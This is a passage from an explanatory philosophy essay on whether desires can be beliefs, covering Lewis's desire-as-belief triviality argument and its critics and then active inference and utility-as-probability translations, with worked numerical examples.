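| Tom refuses, and taking it would not have been good | 1/4 | 0 |

Her credence in each of A and Å is now 2/3. Her credence in both is 1/3, but it would be 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 if they were still independent. By the thesis, she now wants Tom to take the job to degree 2/3. If she then heard that he had taken it, her credence that this was good would fall to 1/2, and her desire would have to fall with it, which contradicts Invariance.

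We can't solve the problem by requiring only that desire and belief roughly match, because the gap between them can be large, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*. If Maya had begun with credences of 0.1 instead of 0.5, her friend's remark would have raised her credence in Å to about 0.53 but left her credence in Å given A at 0.1.

Lewis's original 1988 proof used evidence that changes credences without making anything certain. Hájek and Pettit explain that as such evidence gets stronger, the credence in Å changes along a straight line. The desirability of A is an average in which we divide by the credence in A, so it generally changes along a curve and stops being equal to the credence in Å.

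Costa, Collins and Levi (1995) conclude in *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* that, roughly, anyone who satisfied the thesis would have to be certain about everything or not care about anything. Bradley and Stefánsson note that this argument relies on Invariance too. Extending Lewis's proof shows why such a result holds. The proof rules out every proposition that an agent is unsure of and whose desirability is strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose she thinks it might be sunny, cloudy or rainy tomorrow. Each of these must have a desirability of 0 or 1. If sun had 1 and rain had 0, "sun or rain" would have a desirability in between, which is ruled out because she is unsure of that too, since it might be cloudy. So sun and rain must be equally desirable, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair.

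### Wanting what has already happened

Lewis argued for Invariance by considering possibilities so specific that they include the facts about what is good. In one of them, pain is the only good thing and we are all about to suffer forever. Lewis says he has to value this possibility highly, because pain is good in it. His actual opinion of pain makes him think the possibility very unlikely, but this doesn't affect its value. If every such possibility has a fixed value, learning A can't change the desirability of A, because it doesn't change the relative likelihood of the possibilities in which A is true.

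Bradley and Stefánsson reply that these possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness. Someone can accept that it would be good if it rained without accepting any claim of the form "it would be good if it were good that it rained".

Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. In that theory, the desirability of a tautology is an average of V(A) and V(not A), weighted by the agent's credences in A and not A. As she becomes certain of A, all the weight moves to V(A), so V(A) approaches the desirability of the tautology. Jeffrey held the tautology's desirability constant, usually at 0, because a tautology is never news. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will isn't exciting, though hearing that you won't would be devastating. Jeffrey concluded that nobody can desire what she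 already believes to be true, and Bradley and Stefánsson find the same thought in Plato's *Symposium*.

How damaging this is to Lewis depends on what we want V to measure. While Dora was waiting to hear about her posting, she gave the coast a desirability of 3, and her four possible postings averaged 0. When she learns she is going to the coast, we could keep the coast at 3 and let the average rise to 3, or keep the average at 0 and lower the coast to 0. She ranks the postings in the same order either way. Invariance is true on the first method, where V measures how highly she rates the coast, and false on the second, where V measures how much difference the news would make to her.

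The second method blocks Lewis's proof but creates a new problem for the thesis. Suppose Maya is almost certain that it would be good for Tom's plane to land safely. When she hears that it has, her desire becomes neutral, so the thesis requires her credence that a safe landing would be good to become neutral too. But nobody starts to doubt that a safe landing is good because the plane has landed. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that only the numbers change, while the order of better and worse outcomes can stay the same. This is reasonable for desirabilities, but if Å has a fixed meaning, rescaling Maya's credence in it changes her opinion.

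Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that the thesis and Invariance are compatible if we separate facts from values. They divide each possible world into a factual part and an evaluative part, and suppose that the agent's credence in the whole is the product of her credences in the parts. If A is purely factual and Å is purely evaluative, they are then independent and remain so whatever facts she learns. The remark by Maya's friend caused trouble because it was about both facts and values.

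People do hear such remarks, and facts can also be evidence about values. If Tom is a good judge of jobs, his taking this one is evidence that it was good. But Bradley and List point out that we shouldn't expect Invariance to hold in that case, because Maya has a reason to value his decision more. They conclude that Lewis's argument is valid only when Invariance is implausible.

Propositions that could come true in several ways pose a harder problem. Suppose Maya's credence that sun would be good is 0.9, her credence that rain would be good is 0.1, and she thinks sun and rain equally likely. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, "sun or rain" has a desirability of 0.5. If a forecast makes rain three times as likely as sun, its desirability falls to 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. But a forecast shouldn't affect her credence in a purely evaluative proposition. Bradley and List accept that in cases like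 this, a proposition's desirability may differ from the agent's credence that it would be good. They think the least objectionable version of the thesis covers only complete descriptions of the facts, and very few everyday desires are that specific.

### Good, if it happens

The philosopher Huw Price replied to Lewis in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989). Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, gives Price's alternative as V(A) = P(Å | A). On this view, the strength of Maya's desire for Tom to take the job equals her credence that it would be good, given that he takes it. After her friend's remark, that credence is 1/2. Lewis's proof no longer works because the credence stays at 1/2 if she learns that Tom took the job, since it was already conditional on his taking it.

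Lewis argued that Price's version amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. G is the same for everyone, so all rational people would ultimately want the same thing. Lewis did not claim that this version was inconsistent, but he called it "a form of anti-Humeanism, sure enough, but not the right form". As Campbell explains, Lewis was looking for a theory on which beliefs determine desires but rational people with the same evidence can still want different things.

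Campbell thinks such a theory is available because each person could have her own G. Maya's might be that the family stays close, and her father's that everyone prospers. They could then have all the same credences and still want different things for Tom. But in that case their difference isn't one of belief, and whatever makes closeness Maya's standard and prosperity her father's looks very much like what Hume would have called a desire.

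Campbell also argues that Lewis's own thesis was already conditional. If H is the proposition that something good happens, it is trivially good that H is true, so under the thesis, H has a desirability of 1 and its negation has 0. Campbell derives P(Å) = P(H | A) from these values, Invariance and Jeffrey's averaging rule. On this view, Lewis was wrong to treat A and Å as two separate propositions that Maya could learn about in any combination.

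However, it is hard to find a proposition that could be Å on this account. Suppose sun, cloud and rain are the only possibilities, and Maya thinks them equally likely. Her credence in sun, given that it doesn't rain, is 1/2. But every proposition built from these three has a credence of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. We could add finer possibilities, but Lewis had argued in his work on conditionals that no fixed proposition can match a conditional credence through all changes of belief. Campbell replies that these results are controversial, and that if Lewis relied on them, he would be giving a different argument from the one he published. Both points are fair, but a different argument could still refute the thesis.

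Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, gives up the search for a matching proposition. In his theory, a rational person desires A as much as she expects good from it:

V(A) = Σ *i* × P(the world is good to degree *i* | A).

Suppose Maya thinks that if Tom takes the job, there is a 0.2 chance that things will be good to degree 10, a 0.5 chance of 4, and a 0.3 chance of −6. The strength of her desire that he take it is then 2 + 2 − 1.8 = 2.2.

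Broome thinks Hume's followers and opponents can both accept this, because they disagree only about whether people's desires make a world good, as Hume's followers think. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the formula follows from Jeffrey's theory once we sort worlds into levels by how good they are. But this works only because they define the levels so that each world's desirability equals its goodness. Someone who denies that rational people must want what is good will reject that step. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) proves that even Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

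### Ann and Bob overboard

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, strengthened Lewis's result and suggested ways to avoid it. One is to use causal decision theory, which values an action by what it would bring about instead of what it would be evidence for. Invariance fails for this measure. In the case of the twins who each choose whether to act nicely or nastily, if you think your twin is equally likely to do either, acting nastily is worth (7 + 1)/2 = 4. Once you learn that you will act nastily, you can be fairly sure that your twin will too, and the value of acting nastily falls to about 1.

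Hájek and Pettit explain why this didn't persuade Lewis, who was a causal decision theorist. He thought the causal measure was right for choosing actions, but that Jeffrey's was adequate for measuring desirability. Winning a million dollars is highly desirable even to someone who can do nothing to bring it about.

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the refutation may apply only to extremely idealised agents, or that decision theory may be unable to express what Hume's opponents mean. A non-ideal agent might never notice a small mismatch between her desires and her beliefs, but this doesn't help much with a gap as large as that between 0.1 and 0.53.

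Bradley and Stefánsson raise an objection that also applies to the causal version and doesn't need Invariance. Suppose you are sailing with two friends, Ann and Bob, who both fall overboard and will drown unless someone saves them. You are 90% sure that it would be good if Ann were saved, so by the thesis you desire this to degree 0.9. You care about Bob equally, and saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one. You would then have to desire saving both to degree 1.8 or so, but no credence can be greater than 1.

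A defender of the thesis could say that you shouldn't be more than 50% sure that saving Ann would be good. But then, with six friends in the water, you couldn't be more than one-sixth sure that saving any particular one would be good, which is absurd. The defender could instead say that saving both Ann and Bob is only slightly better than saving Ann alone. If your credences were 0.9 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, saving Bob as well would add only about 5%, but most people who had rescued Ann would still risk a lot to save Bob.

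She might also object that "twice as desirable" is meaningless, since the zero of utility is arbitrary. But the thesis fixes the scale, because something certain not to be good gets 0 and something certain to be good gets 1. If the worst case is that both friends drown, saying that saving both is "twice as desirable" as saving Ann means you would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and an even chance of saving both or neither.

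The objection succeeds because the simple thesis does not distinguish how sure we are that something is good from how good it is. Similarly, we can be equally sure that a giraffe and a skyscraper are tall without thinking they are the same height.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but deny that Å must be the same proposition for everyone at all times. "I am hungry" expresses a different proposition when someone else says it, and philosophers call such expressions indexical. If "good" is also indexical, its meaning may depend on the believer's state of mind. When Maya's credences change after her friend's remark, "it would be good if Tom took the job" may express a different proposition, and her credence in that proposition may still match her desire.

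Lewis had anticipated this and thought it too easy. If Maya's desire has a strength of 0.6 and her credence in rain tomorrow is also 0.6, we could let Å be "it will rain tomorrow", and choose another proposition when either number changes. The equation would hold, but Å would have nothing to do with what is good.

So Hájek and Pettit look for theories of value that give a reason for the change. On the subjectivist view that G. E. Moore described, calling something good means saying that one approves of it. A familiar objection is that, on this view, Maya and her father don't disagree when she calls the job good and he denies it, because each is only reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that they can still have something to argue about if they assume that their minds work alike, since a difference in approval then suggests that one of them has made a mistake.

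But even if subjectivism is true, it doesn't follow that desires are beliefs. Maya's belief that she approves of the job is about her approval, which seems to be the desire or something very close to it. She could be wrong about what she approves of, and then she would have the belief without the approval.

Hájek and Pettit's other suggestion avoids this problem. On some moral theories, the right action for an agent is the one with the best expected results by her own credences. What is right for her then changes with her credences, without any appeal to her desires. However, an agent who knew her own credences and could do the calculation would usually be certain which action was right, so her credence that a given action was right would be 1 or 0, while desires come in many strengths. Bradley and Stefánsson add that Hájek and Pettit's version still has only two levels of goodness, so the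 example of Ann and Bob refutes it too.

Their own proposal combines shifting meanings with many levels. If Åᵢ says that A would be good to degree *i*, then

V(A) = Σ *i* × P(Åᵢ).

This fits the case of Ann and Bob, because we can be almost certain that saving one would be good to degree 5 and that saving both would be good to degree 10.

Suppose Dora learns that she is going to either the coast or the hills, which had desirabilities of 3 and 1. She thinks them equally likely, so their average desirability is now 2. If we set this average back to 0, the coast becomes 1 and the hills −1. The meaning of "good to degree 1" has shifted, because it used to be true of the hills and is now true of the coast, although she still ranks the coast above the hills. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that neither Lewis's proof nor his results about conditionals apply here, because both assume that propositions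 keep the same content when someone learns something.

The proposal is consistent, but "good to degree 1" now means something like "better than I expected by 1". Maya can believe this about a safe landing before she hears the news and stop believing it afterwards, without changing her mind about whether safe landings are good. So the beliefs that match her desires are about how outcomes compare with her expectations, not simply about what is good.

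### Would the thesis refute Hume?

Campbell quotes Graham Oddie, who called Lewis's proof "a massive problem for realism about value", the view that some things really are good whatever anyone thinks. As Bradley and Stefánsson explain it, Oddie thought an ideal agent would want exactly what she believed to be good, and Lewis seemed to have shown that such an agent would be irrational.

Bradley and Stefánsson think that much less depends on the thesis. They read it as requiring rational people's desires to match certain beliefs. On this reading, it doesn't imply that those desires *are* beliefs, or that less rational people can't have the beliefs without the desires. Michael Smith, who defends Hume, had already allowed that rationality may require certain beliefs and desires to occur together. A follower of Hume could also accept a version of the thesis in which Å means "A would satisfy my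 considered desires". So Hume could be right even if the thesis were true. If it were false, his opponents could still be right, because beliefs might determine desires in some way that the equation doesn't capture.

Lewis understood his target differently, according to Hájek and Pettit. He regarded "desires necessarily connected to beliefs" and "states that are both at once" as equivalent descriptions of it. But we can't determine from an equation between two numbers which description is correct. Similarly, two clock faces may always show the same time because a single mechanism drives both or because someone keeps two mechanisms in step.

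A mismatch between the strength of a desire and the strength of the corresponding belief would be more informative, because the two could never differ if a desire were a degree of confidence in one fixed proposition about goodness. Lewis's proof rules out this identity if we assume Invariance, and the case of Ann and Bob makes it implausible without that assumption. Neither rules out that a desire is a belief about *how* good something is, or about something other than goodness.

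### Desires as beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory, whose account of direction of fit relied on reasons, defends a theory of this kind in his book *Desire as Belief* (2021). He holds that wanting to do something is the same as believing that you have a reason to do it. This is a claim about what desires are, not only about which desires a rational person would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, T. M. Scanlon made a similar claim earlier about the desires that motivate us.

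Gregory (2022) argues that his theory explains why it makes sense to act on our desires. Radioman, whose chip makes him turn on radios, has an urge but no apparent reason to turn them on. If wanting to turn on a radio involved believing there was a reason to, turning it on would make sense for him, because being rational means responding as well as you can to the reasons you have. The theory also implies that desires can be mistaken. Hume claimed that it is not unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Gregory replies that this preference is foolish because it misrepresents how much each matters.

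Lewis's equation doesn't obviously apply to this theory. A strong desire could be a belief that there is a strong reason, rather than a confident belief that there is some reason. You could then be equally sure that you have a reason to save Ann and that you have a reason to save both friends, and still have a stronger desire to save both.

An obvious objection is that people often recognise reasons to do things they don't want to do. In Gregory's example, Sarah says there are good reasons for her to give to charity but she doesn't want to. Gregory replies, in *How verbal reports of desire may mislead*, that we have far more desires than we mention. You may simultaneously want to go for a walk to think, go for a run for the exercise, and stay at your desk to write. You might even have a very weak desire to eat your car, for the iron. We normally mention only what is informative, so when Sarah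 says she doesn't want to give, she may mean only that she has no desire to give that is strong enough to mention.

This works well if Sarah would just rather spend the money on something else. It is less convincing for the depressed woman who still believes she ought to visit her sick neighbour but has no inclination to go. She thinks she has a strong reason to visit, so Gregory seems to have to say that she still strongly wants to. He could add that depression stops her desire from moving her, as an anaesthetic would. But she would probably say that she has lost the desire, and Gregory would have to tell her that she is wrong.

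People also want things that they think they have no reason to pursue, as addicts sometimes do. Gregory (2021, p. 99) points out that beliefs can survive our own rejection of them. A man may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still act as if they weren't. Similarly, a smoker may conclude that she has no reason to smoke while part of her still believes that she does. The comparison helps only if the man's behaviour shows a belief. A critic could say that he has a habit or a bias instead, and that the smoker has a craving.

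Such cases may better fit a theory, which the encyclopedia attributes to Dennis Stampe and Graham Oddie, that to desire something is for it to *appear* good. A cigarette might look good to someone who knows it isn't, just as the lines in the optical illusion still look unequal after we have measured them. Stampe observes that we can consistently say something is good but doesn't seem good to us, whereas it sounds contradictory to say we want something that doesn't seem good in any way. Gregory objects that desires respond to evidence, as beliefs do and illusions don't. Maya may stop wanting Tom to take the job once she hears that the company is about to collapse. But she would also stop wanting it if her desire had depended on a separate belief that the job was secure, so the example doesn't show that the desire was itself a belief.

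Animals are a problem for both theories. The encyclopedia notes that rats seem to want to get away from cats, but don't seem to have any idea of goodness. It is just as hard to believe that they have beliefs about reasons. The rats that ran to the metal stick when they were short of salt had never needed salt before, so it is hard to see when they could have formed the belief that they had a reason to seek it. Gregory could deny that rats have desires in his sense, or say that their beliefs about reasons are much simpler than ours. If he denies that they have desires, he has to explain why a thirsty person's wish for water is a belief when a thirsty rat's urge to drink is not.

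## Can goals be written as predictions?

A thirsty rat probably has expectations about what will happen next. Some neuroscientists and philosophers think that its urge to drink is one of these expectations. On their view, the rat predicts that it will drink and then makes the prediction come true. The best-known theory of this kind is active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. In it, perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's model of the world and what the agent observes.

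### Correcting a prediction or making it true

*Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes two ways the brain reduces the mismatch between its predictions and its sensory input. In perception, it revises its predictions to fit the input. In action, a strong prediction moves the body until the input fits the prediction. When a woman reaches for a mug, her brain predicts the sensations of a hand already on the mug, and her reflexes move her hand until those sensations arrive. A hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it, and it expects this because it expects not to be hungry later.

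A robot designed to shake hands shows how one expectation could work as either a belief or a desire. A single parameter determines how far the robot revises its initial expectation of the handshake when it feels the other person's hand. Suppose it expects their hands to move 10 centimetres, but the person moves only 2. If the parameter is 0.1, the robot revises its expectation by a tenth of the difference, to 9.2 centimetres, and its handshake is forceful. If the parameter is 0.9, its expectation falls to 2.8 centimetres and its handshake is weak and passive. So the parameter sets the expectation's direction of fit, from nearly that of a desire to nearly that of a belief.

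In active inference, the parameter corresponds to "precision", the weight the brain gives to a prediction relative to the evidence. Yon and colleagues object that giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence. The prediction that the woman's hand is on the mug can move her hand only if her brain largely ignores the evidence that it is still by her side. But people can watch their hands as they reach, and correct the movement if something disturbs it. The robot has the same problem. With the parameter at 0.1, it hardly registers what the other person is doing, and at 0.9 it hardly pulls. If it stored the position of the hands separately from its target, it could register the position accurately and still pull with any force.

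Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain's hierarchy may not distinguish beliefs from desires. For example, the spinal cord might just carry out whatever movement it receives as a prediction. But they hold that at least one level must make the distinction.

### The dark room

If an agent's only aim is to avoid prediction errors, it seems that it should stay in a dark, quiet room, where it could predict everything it observed. The usual reply is that animals predict good outcomes and keep predicting them despite contrary evidence. An animal in the dark room goes on predicting a full stomach as it gets hungrier, so its prediction error grows until it leaves to find food. In *Beyond desire?* (2019), the philosopher Andy Clark argues that desires are webs of prior beliefs of this kind, and writes that "a single construct here plays the role of belief and desire".

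Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?*, argues that such solutions either don't fit the evidence or require too much computation. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024), describe a later argument of his about learning. Suppose a woman gets water because she predicts that she drinks when she is thirsty. She has to keep this prediction through a long afternoon of thirst without a drink, or she would revise it instead of going to the tap. But she has to change it at once if she hears that the tap water is contaminated. We could add "unless the water is contaminated" to the prediction, but it would also need exceptions for seawater, other people's drinks, and countless other cases. If her desires are separate from her predictions, she only has to lower the value she places on tap water.

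We also need a separate desire to explain why she doesn't drink if the news changes only her belief about what the water would do to her, since that belief will stop her only if she wants to stay well.

Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, discuss the reply that the brain gives some predictions priority over others. Her prediction that she will stay well might then override her prediction that she will drink. Her brain may work this way, but we still need to know what sets the priorities. If the brain ranks predictions by how much it matters to her that they come true, the ranking functions as a desire. Junker and colleagues object similarly to explanations in which an agent adjusts precision to suit its needs.

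Addiction is another difficult case. Yon and colleagues note that people can expect a drug to be unpleasant and still feel a strong compulsion to take it. A defender of the single construct could answer that the addict makes two predictions, one about how the drug will feel and another about what he will do. This is consistent, but the second prediction would have to motivate him without responding to evidence in the usual way. It would have to make him seek the drug even if he had good evidence that he was about to be locked in a clinic.

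### Turning utilities into probabilities

In 2015, Friston and colleagues introduced a version of active inference that includes planning. The agent considers several policies and compares what it expects to observe under each one with its "prior preferences", a probability distribution that gives higher probabilities to observations it wants more. We can get such a distribution from any utility function over a finite number of outcomes by setting

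P(*o*) = exp(u(*o*)) / Σ exp(u(*o′*)),

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes *o′*.

Suppose a fox will either find food tonight or find none, and that food has a utility of ln 9 (about 2.2) and no food has a utility of 0. The exponentials of these utilities are 9 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives preferred probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. To recover the utilities, we take the logarithms of these probabilities, which are about −0.105 and −2.303. Both are lower than the original utilities by the same amount, so they still differ by ln 9 and the fox ranks its options as before.

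The same method gives Ada, the forager with the mushroom, preferred probabilities of 0.88 for a good meal, 0.12 for hunger and about 10⁻⁴⁴ for death. If we average the logarithms of these probabilities using her ordinary credences, eating scores −20.3 and abstaining −2.1. Both scores are 1.13 lower than her original totals, so she still abstains. But she actually predicts a 0.2 chance of dying if she eats the mushroom. If she predicted 10⁻⁴⁴ instead, she would have no reason to abstain.

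*What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?* (2019) makes the same point with the example of someone born into poverty, who may be very likely to lack basic goods without wanting to. It describes this way of planning as a "notational variant" of Bayesian decision theory if utilities and log probabilities coincide. *Active inference* (2019), which compares the theory with reinforcement learning, finds that we can rewrite any reward function as a log probability over outcomes and get identical behaviour.

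In a related method called control as inference, the agent imagines an extra event, "success", whose probability depends on the outcome. For the fox, success could have a probability of 1 if it finds food and 1/9 if it doesn't. These two numbers represent the fox's goal, replacing the probability of finding food used in the first method. The agent then works out which actions are most likely, given that it succeeds. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) treats the two methods as different ways of implementing one underlying duality.

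### Describing the world in fewer bits

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), the AI researcher John Wentworth gives a related translation that doesn't involve brains. It relies on the fact that messages are shortest on average when common events have short codes and rare events have long ones. The best code for an event with probability *p* is −log₂ *p* bits long, ignoring rounding.

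Suppose we design a code for a world in which the fox finds food 90% of the time. The code uses 0.15 bits to report "food" and 3.32 bits to report "no food". If the fox hunts in a wood where its chance of finding food is 0.7, the report takes 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 3.32 = 1.10 bits on average. If it hunts in a field where the chance is 0.6, the average is 1.42 bits. By choosing the wood, the fox both maximises its expected utility and minimises the average length of the report. Wentworth proves that the same choice always does both, because the code length is the utility with its sign reversed, its unit changed and a constant added.

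Wentworth takes an example from Flint's essay *Ground of Optimization*, in which a builder turns a pile of timber into a house. We can describe this as making the world match a model in which there is probably already a house. The builder doesn't believe this model, and Wentworth says he uses a "wrong" model on purpose, to describe where the builder is pushing the world.

The translation is harder if there is no limit to what an agent wants. If each extra paperclip adds 1 to its utility, the exponentials grow without end and we can't scale them to add up to 1. Wentworth leaves the total infinite and compares only how many more bits one outcome takes to encode than another, which is all the agent needs to choose.

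One commenter, Alex Mennen, noticed that Wentworth's model uses only utilities, whereas Nesov's method, applied earlier to Dora's credences and desirabilities, multiplies each utility by a credence. So two agents with the same utilities get the same model even if their credences are completely different.

We can write any goal as a probability distribution, so doing so is no evidence that the goal is a prediction. We could also turn the heights of mountains into a probability distribution, by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total, but Everest's number wouldn't be a prediction about Everest. To find out whether an agent's goals are predictions, we have to look at how the agent uses the numbers.

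### Expected free energy

In active inference, an agent is most likely to choose the policy with the lowest expected free energy. In the simplest version, the expected free energy of a policy π is

G(π) = −E[ln P(*o*)] − E[information gain],

where both averages are over the observations the agent expects if it follows π. The first term is low when the agent expects observations that it prefers. Apart from the choice of unit, it is Wentworth's average description length. The second term lowers the score of policies that will teach the agent something. The information gain measures how far an observation would move the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (2021) adds a similar term for what the agent would learn about how the world works.

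Suppose our fox can visit one of two barns. The old barn has food on half of all nights, at random. The new barn either has food every night or never has any, and the fox thinks these equally likely. The fox's chance of eating tonight is 0.5 in both, so the first term is −(0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1) = 1.20 for each. It would learn nothing from visiting the old barn, but one visit to the new barn would show whether that barn always or never has food, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.69.

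| | First term | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old barn | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |
| New barn | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The fox will tend to visit the new barn. It would prefer the old one only if the chance of food there were above 0.82.

Now that information counts, the scale of the utilities affects the fox's choice. If we double the fox's utilities, the preferred probabilities become 0.988 and 0.012, and the old barn needs only a 0.66 chance of food to be chosen. In ordinary expected utility theory, doubling every utility doesn't change any choices. A fox that maximised expected utility would also have no preference between the barns tonight, unless it valued knowledge for its own sake or could use what it learned on a later night.

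Expected free energy predicts a particular amount of curiosity, so it is more than a change of notation. We could test this prediction on real foxes, but the test would measure how much foxes value information, and we could still describe a curious fox as having a desire to learn. The first term also still requires a goal. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025) stresses that minimising free energy alone doesn't produce goal-directed behaviour. Someone has to specify the preferred distribution, which effectively means designing a reward function.

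### Which numbers does experience change?

Friston and colleagues wrote in 2015 that preferred outcomes are the outcomes an agent expects to bring about. Junker and colleagues reply that "belief" in this literature is a technical term for any probability distribution. To find out whether a distribution is a belief in the ordinary sense, they ask how the agent uses it and when the agent revises it.

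The standard models store their numbers in three tables. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state of the world, table B the probability that one state will follow another under each policy, and table C the preferred probabilities. Suppose an agent prefers seeing red to seeing blue, and explores a place where everything is blue. It revises table A until it expects to see blue wherever it goes. Table C doesn't change, so the agent still prefers red. Hume's followers would say that people, too, often expect one thing and want another.

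According to Junker and colleagues, Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer similarly argued in 2022 that some terms in the formula for expected free energy play the role that everyday psychology gives to desires. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using the theory to assess agency in AI systems, also treats the agent's estimates of hidden states as belief-like and its prior preferences as desire-like.

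The handshake robot fails this test because it has only one expectation to revise. So does the animal that leaves the dark room because it keeps predicting a full stomach. Junker and colleagues therefore distinguish this optimistic version of the theory, which is meant to do without desires, from the later version with table C, which is not.

However, some models do revise table C. In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off*, agents learn their preferences from what they observe. In a simple version, the fox starts with a count of 1 for food and 1 for no food, adds 1 to the relevant count each night, and prefers outcomes in proportion to their counts. After eight nights without food, the counts are 1 and 9, so its preferred probabilities are 0.1 for food and 0.9 for no food. It now prefers going hungry as strongly as our original fox preferred eating. The paper reports that its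 simulated agents similarly sought out obstacles if they had met them more often than the goal.

They conclude that such an agent loses the advantage of having separate tables, because what it prefers and what it expects will converge. They compare it to a visitor to an Italian village who orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and decides that it must be his favourite food. Real diners can tell from one mouthful that they dislike a dish.

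Whether experience changes a state doesn't settle whether it is a belief or a desire. The thirsty rats had to taste sugar water before they would work harder for it, and we could still call what they acquired a desire. But they learned from how the drink tasted to them, while the fox's preferences follow how often things happen, as a prediction should. Some beliefs also resist experience, since a father may go on believing that his son is innocent whatever the evidence. Table C is like a desire mainly because the agent uses it to judge policies and uses the other two tables to predict their results. If we swapped the preferred probabilities of red and blue, the agent would choose differently but would predict the same results from each policy.

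This is true of the programs because their designers gave them separate tables, just as Savage built the separation into his decision theory. To find out whether a fox's brain has anything like table C, we would need experiments like those in which rats stopped pressing a lever for food that had made them ill.

Beliefs and preferences can also affect each other when they are kept in separate tables. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) treats them as distinct components, but lets an agent have preferences about its own beliefs. The agent balances how much it would like to hold a belief against a penalty for moving away from what it believed before. Suppose a novelist has a credence of 0.1 that her book is good, and being certain that it is good would be worth ln 9 more to her than being certain that it is bad. If the benefit rises in proportion to her credence, and we measure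 the penalty in the same way as information gain, the best balance multiplies her odds by 9, from 1:9 to 1:1. Her credence rises to 0.5, although she has learned nothing new about the book.
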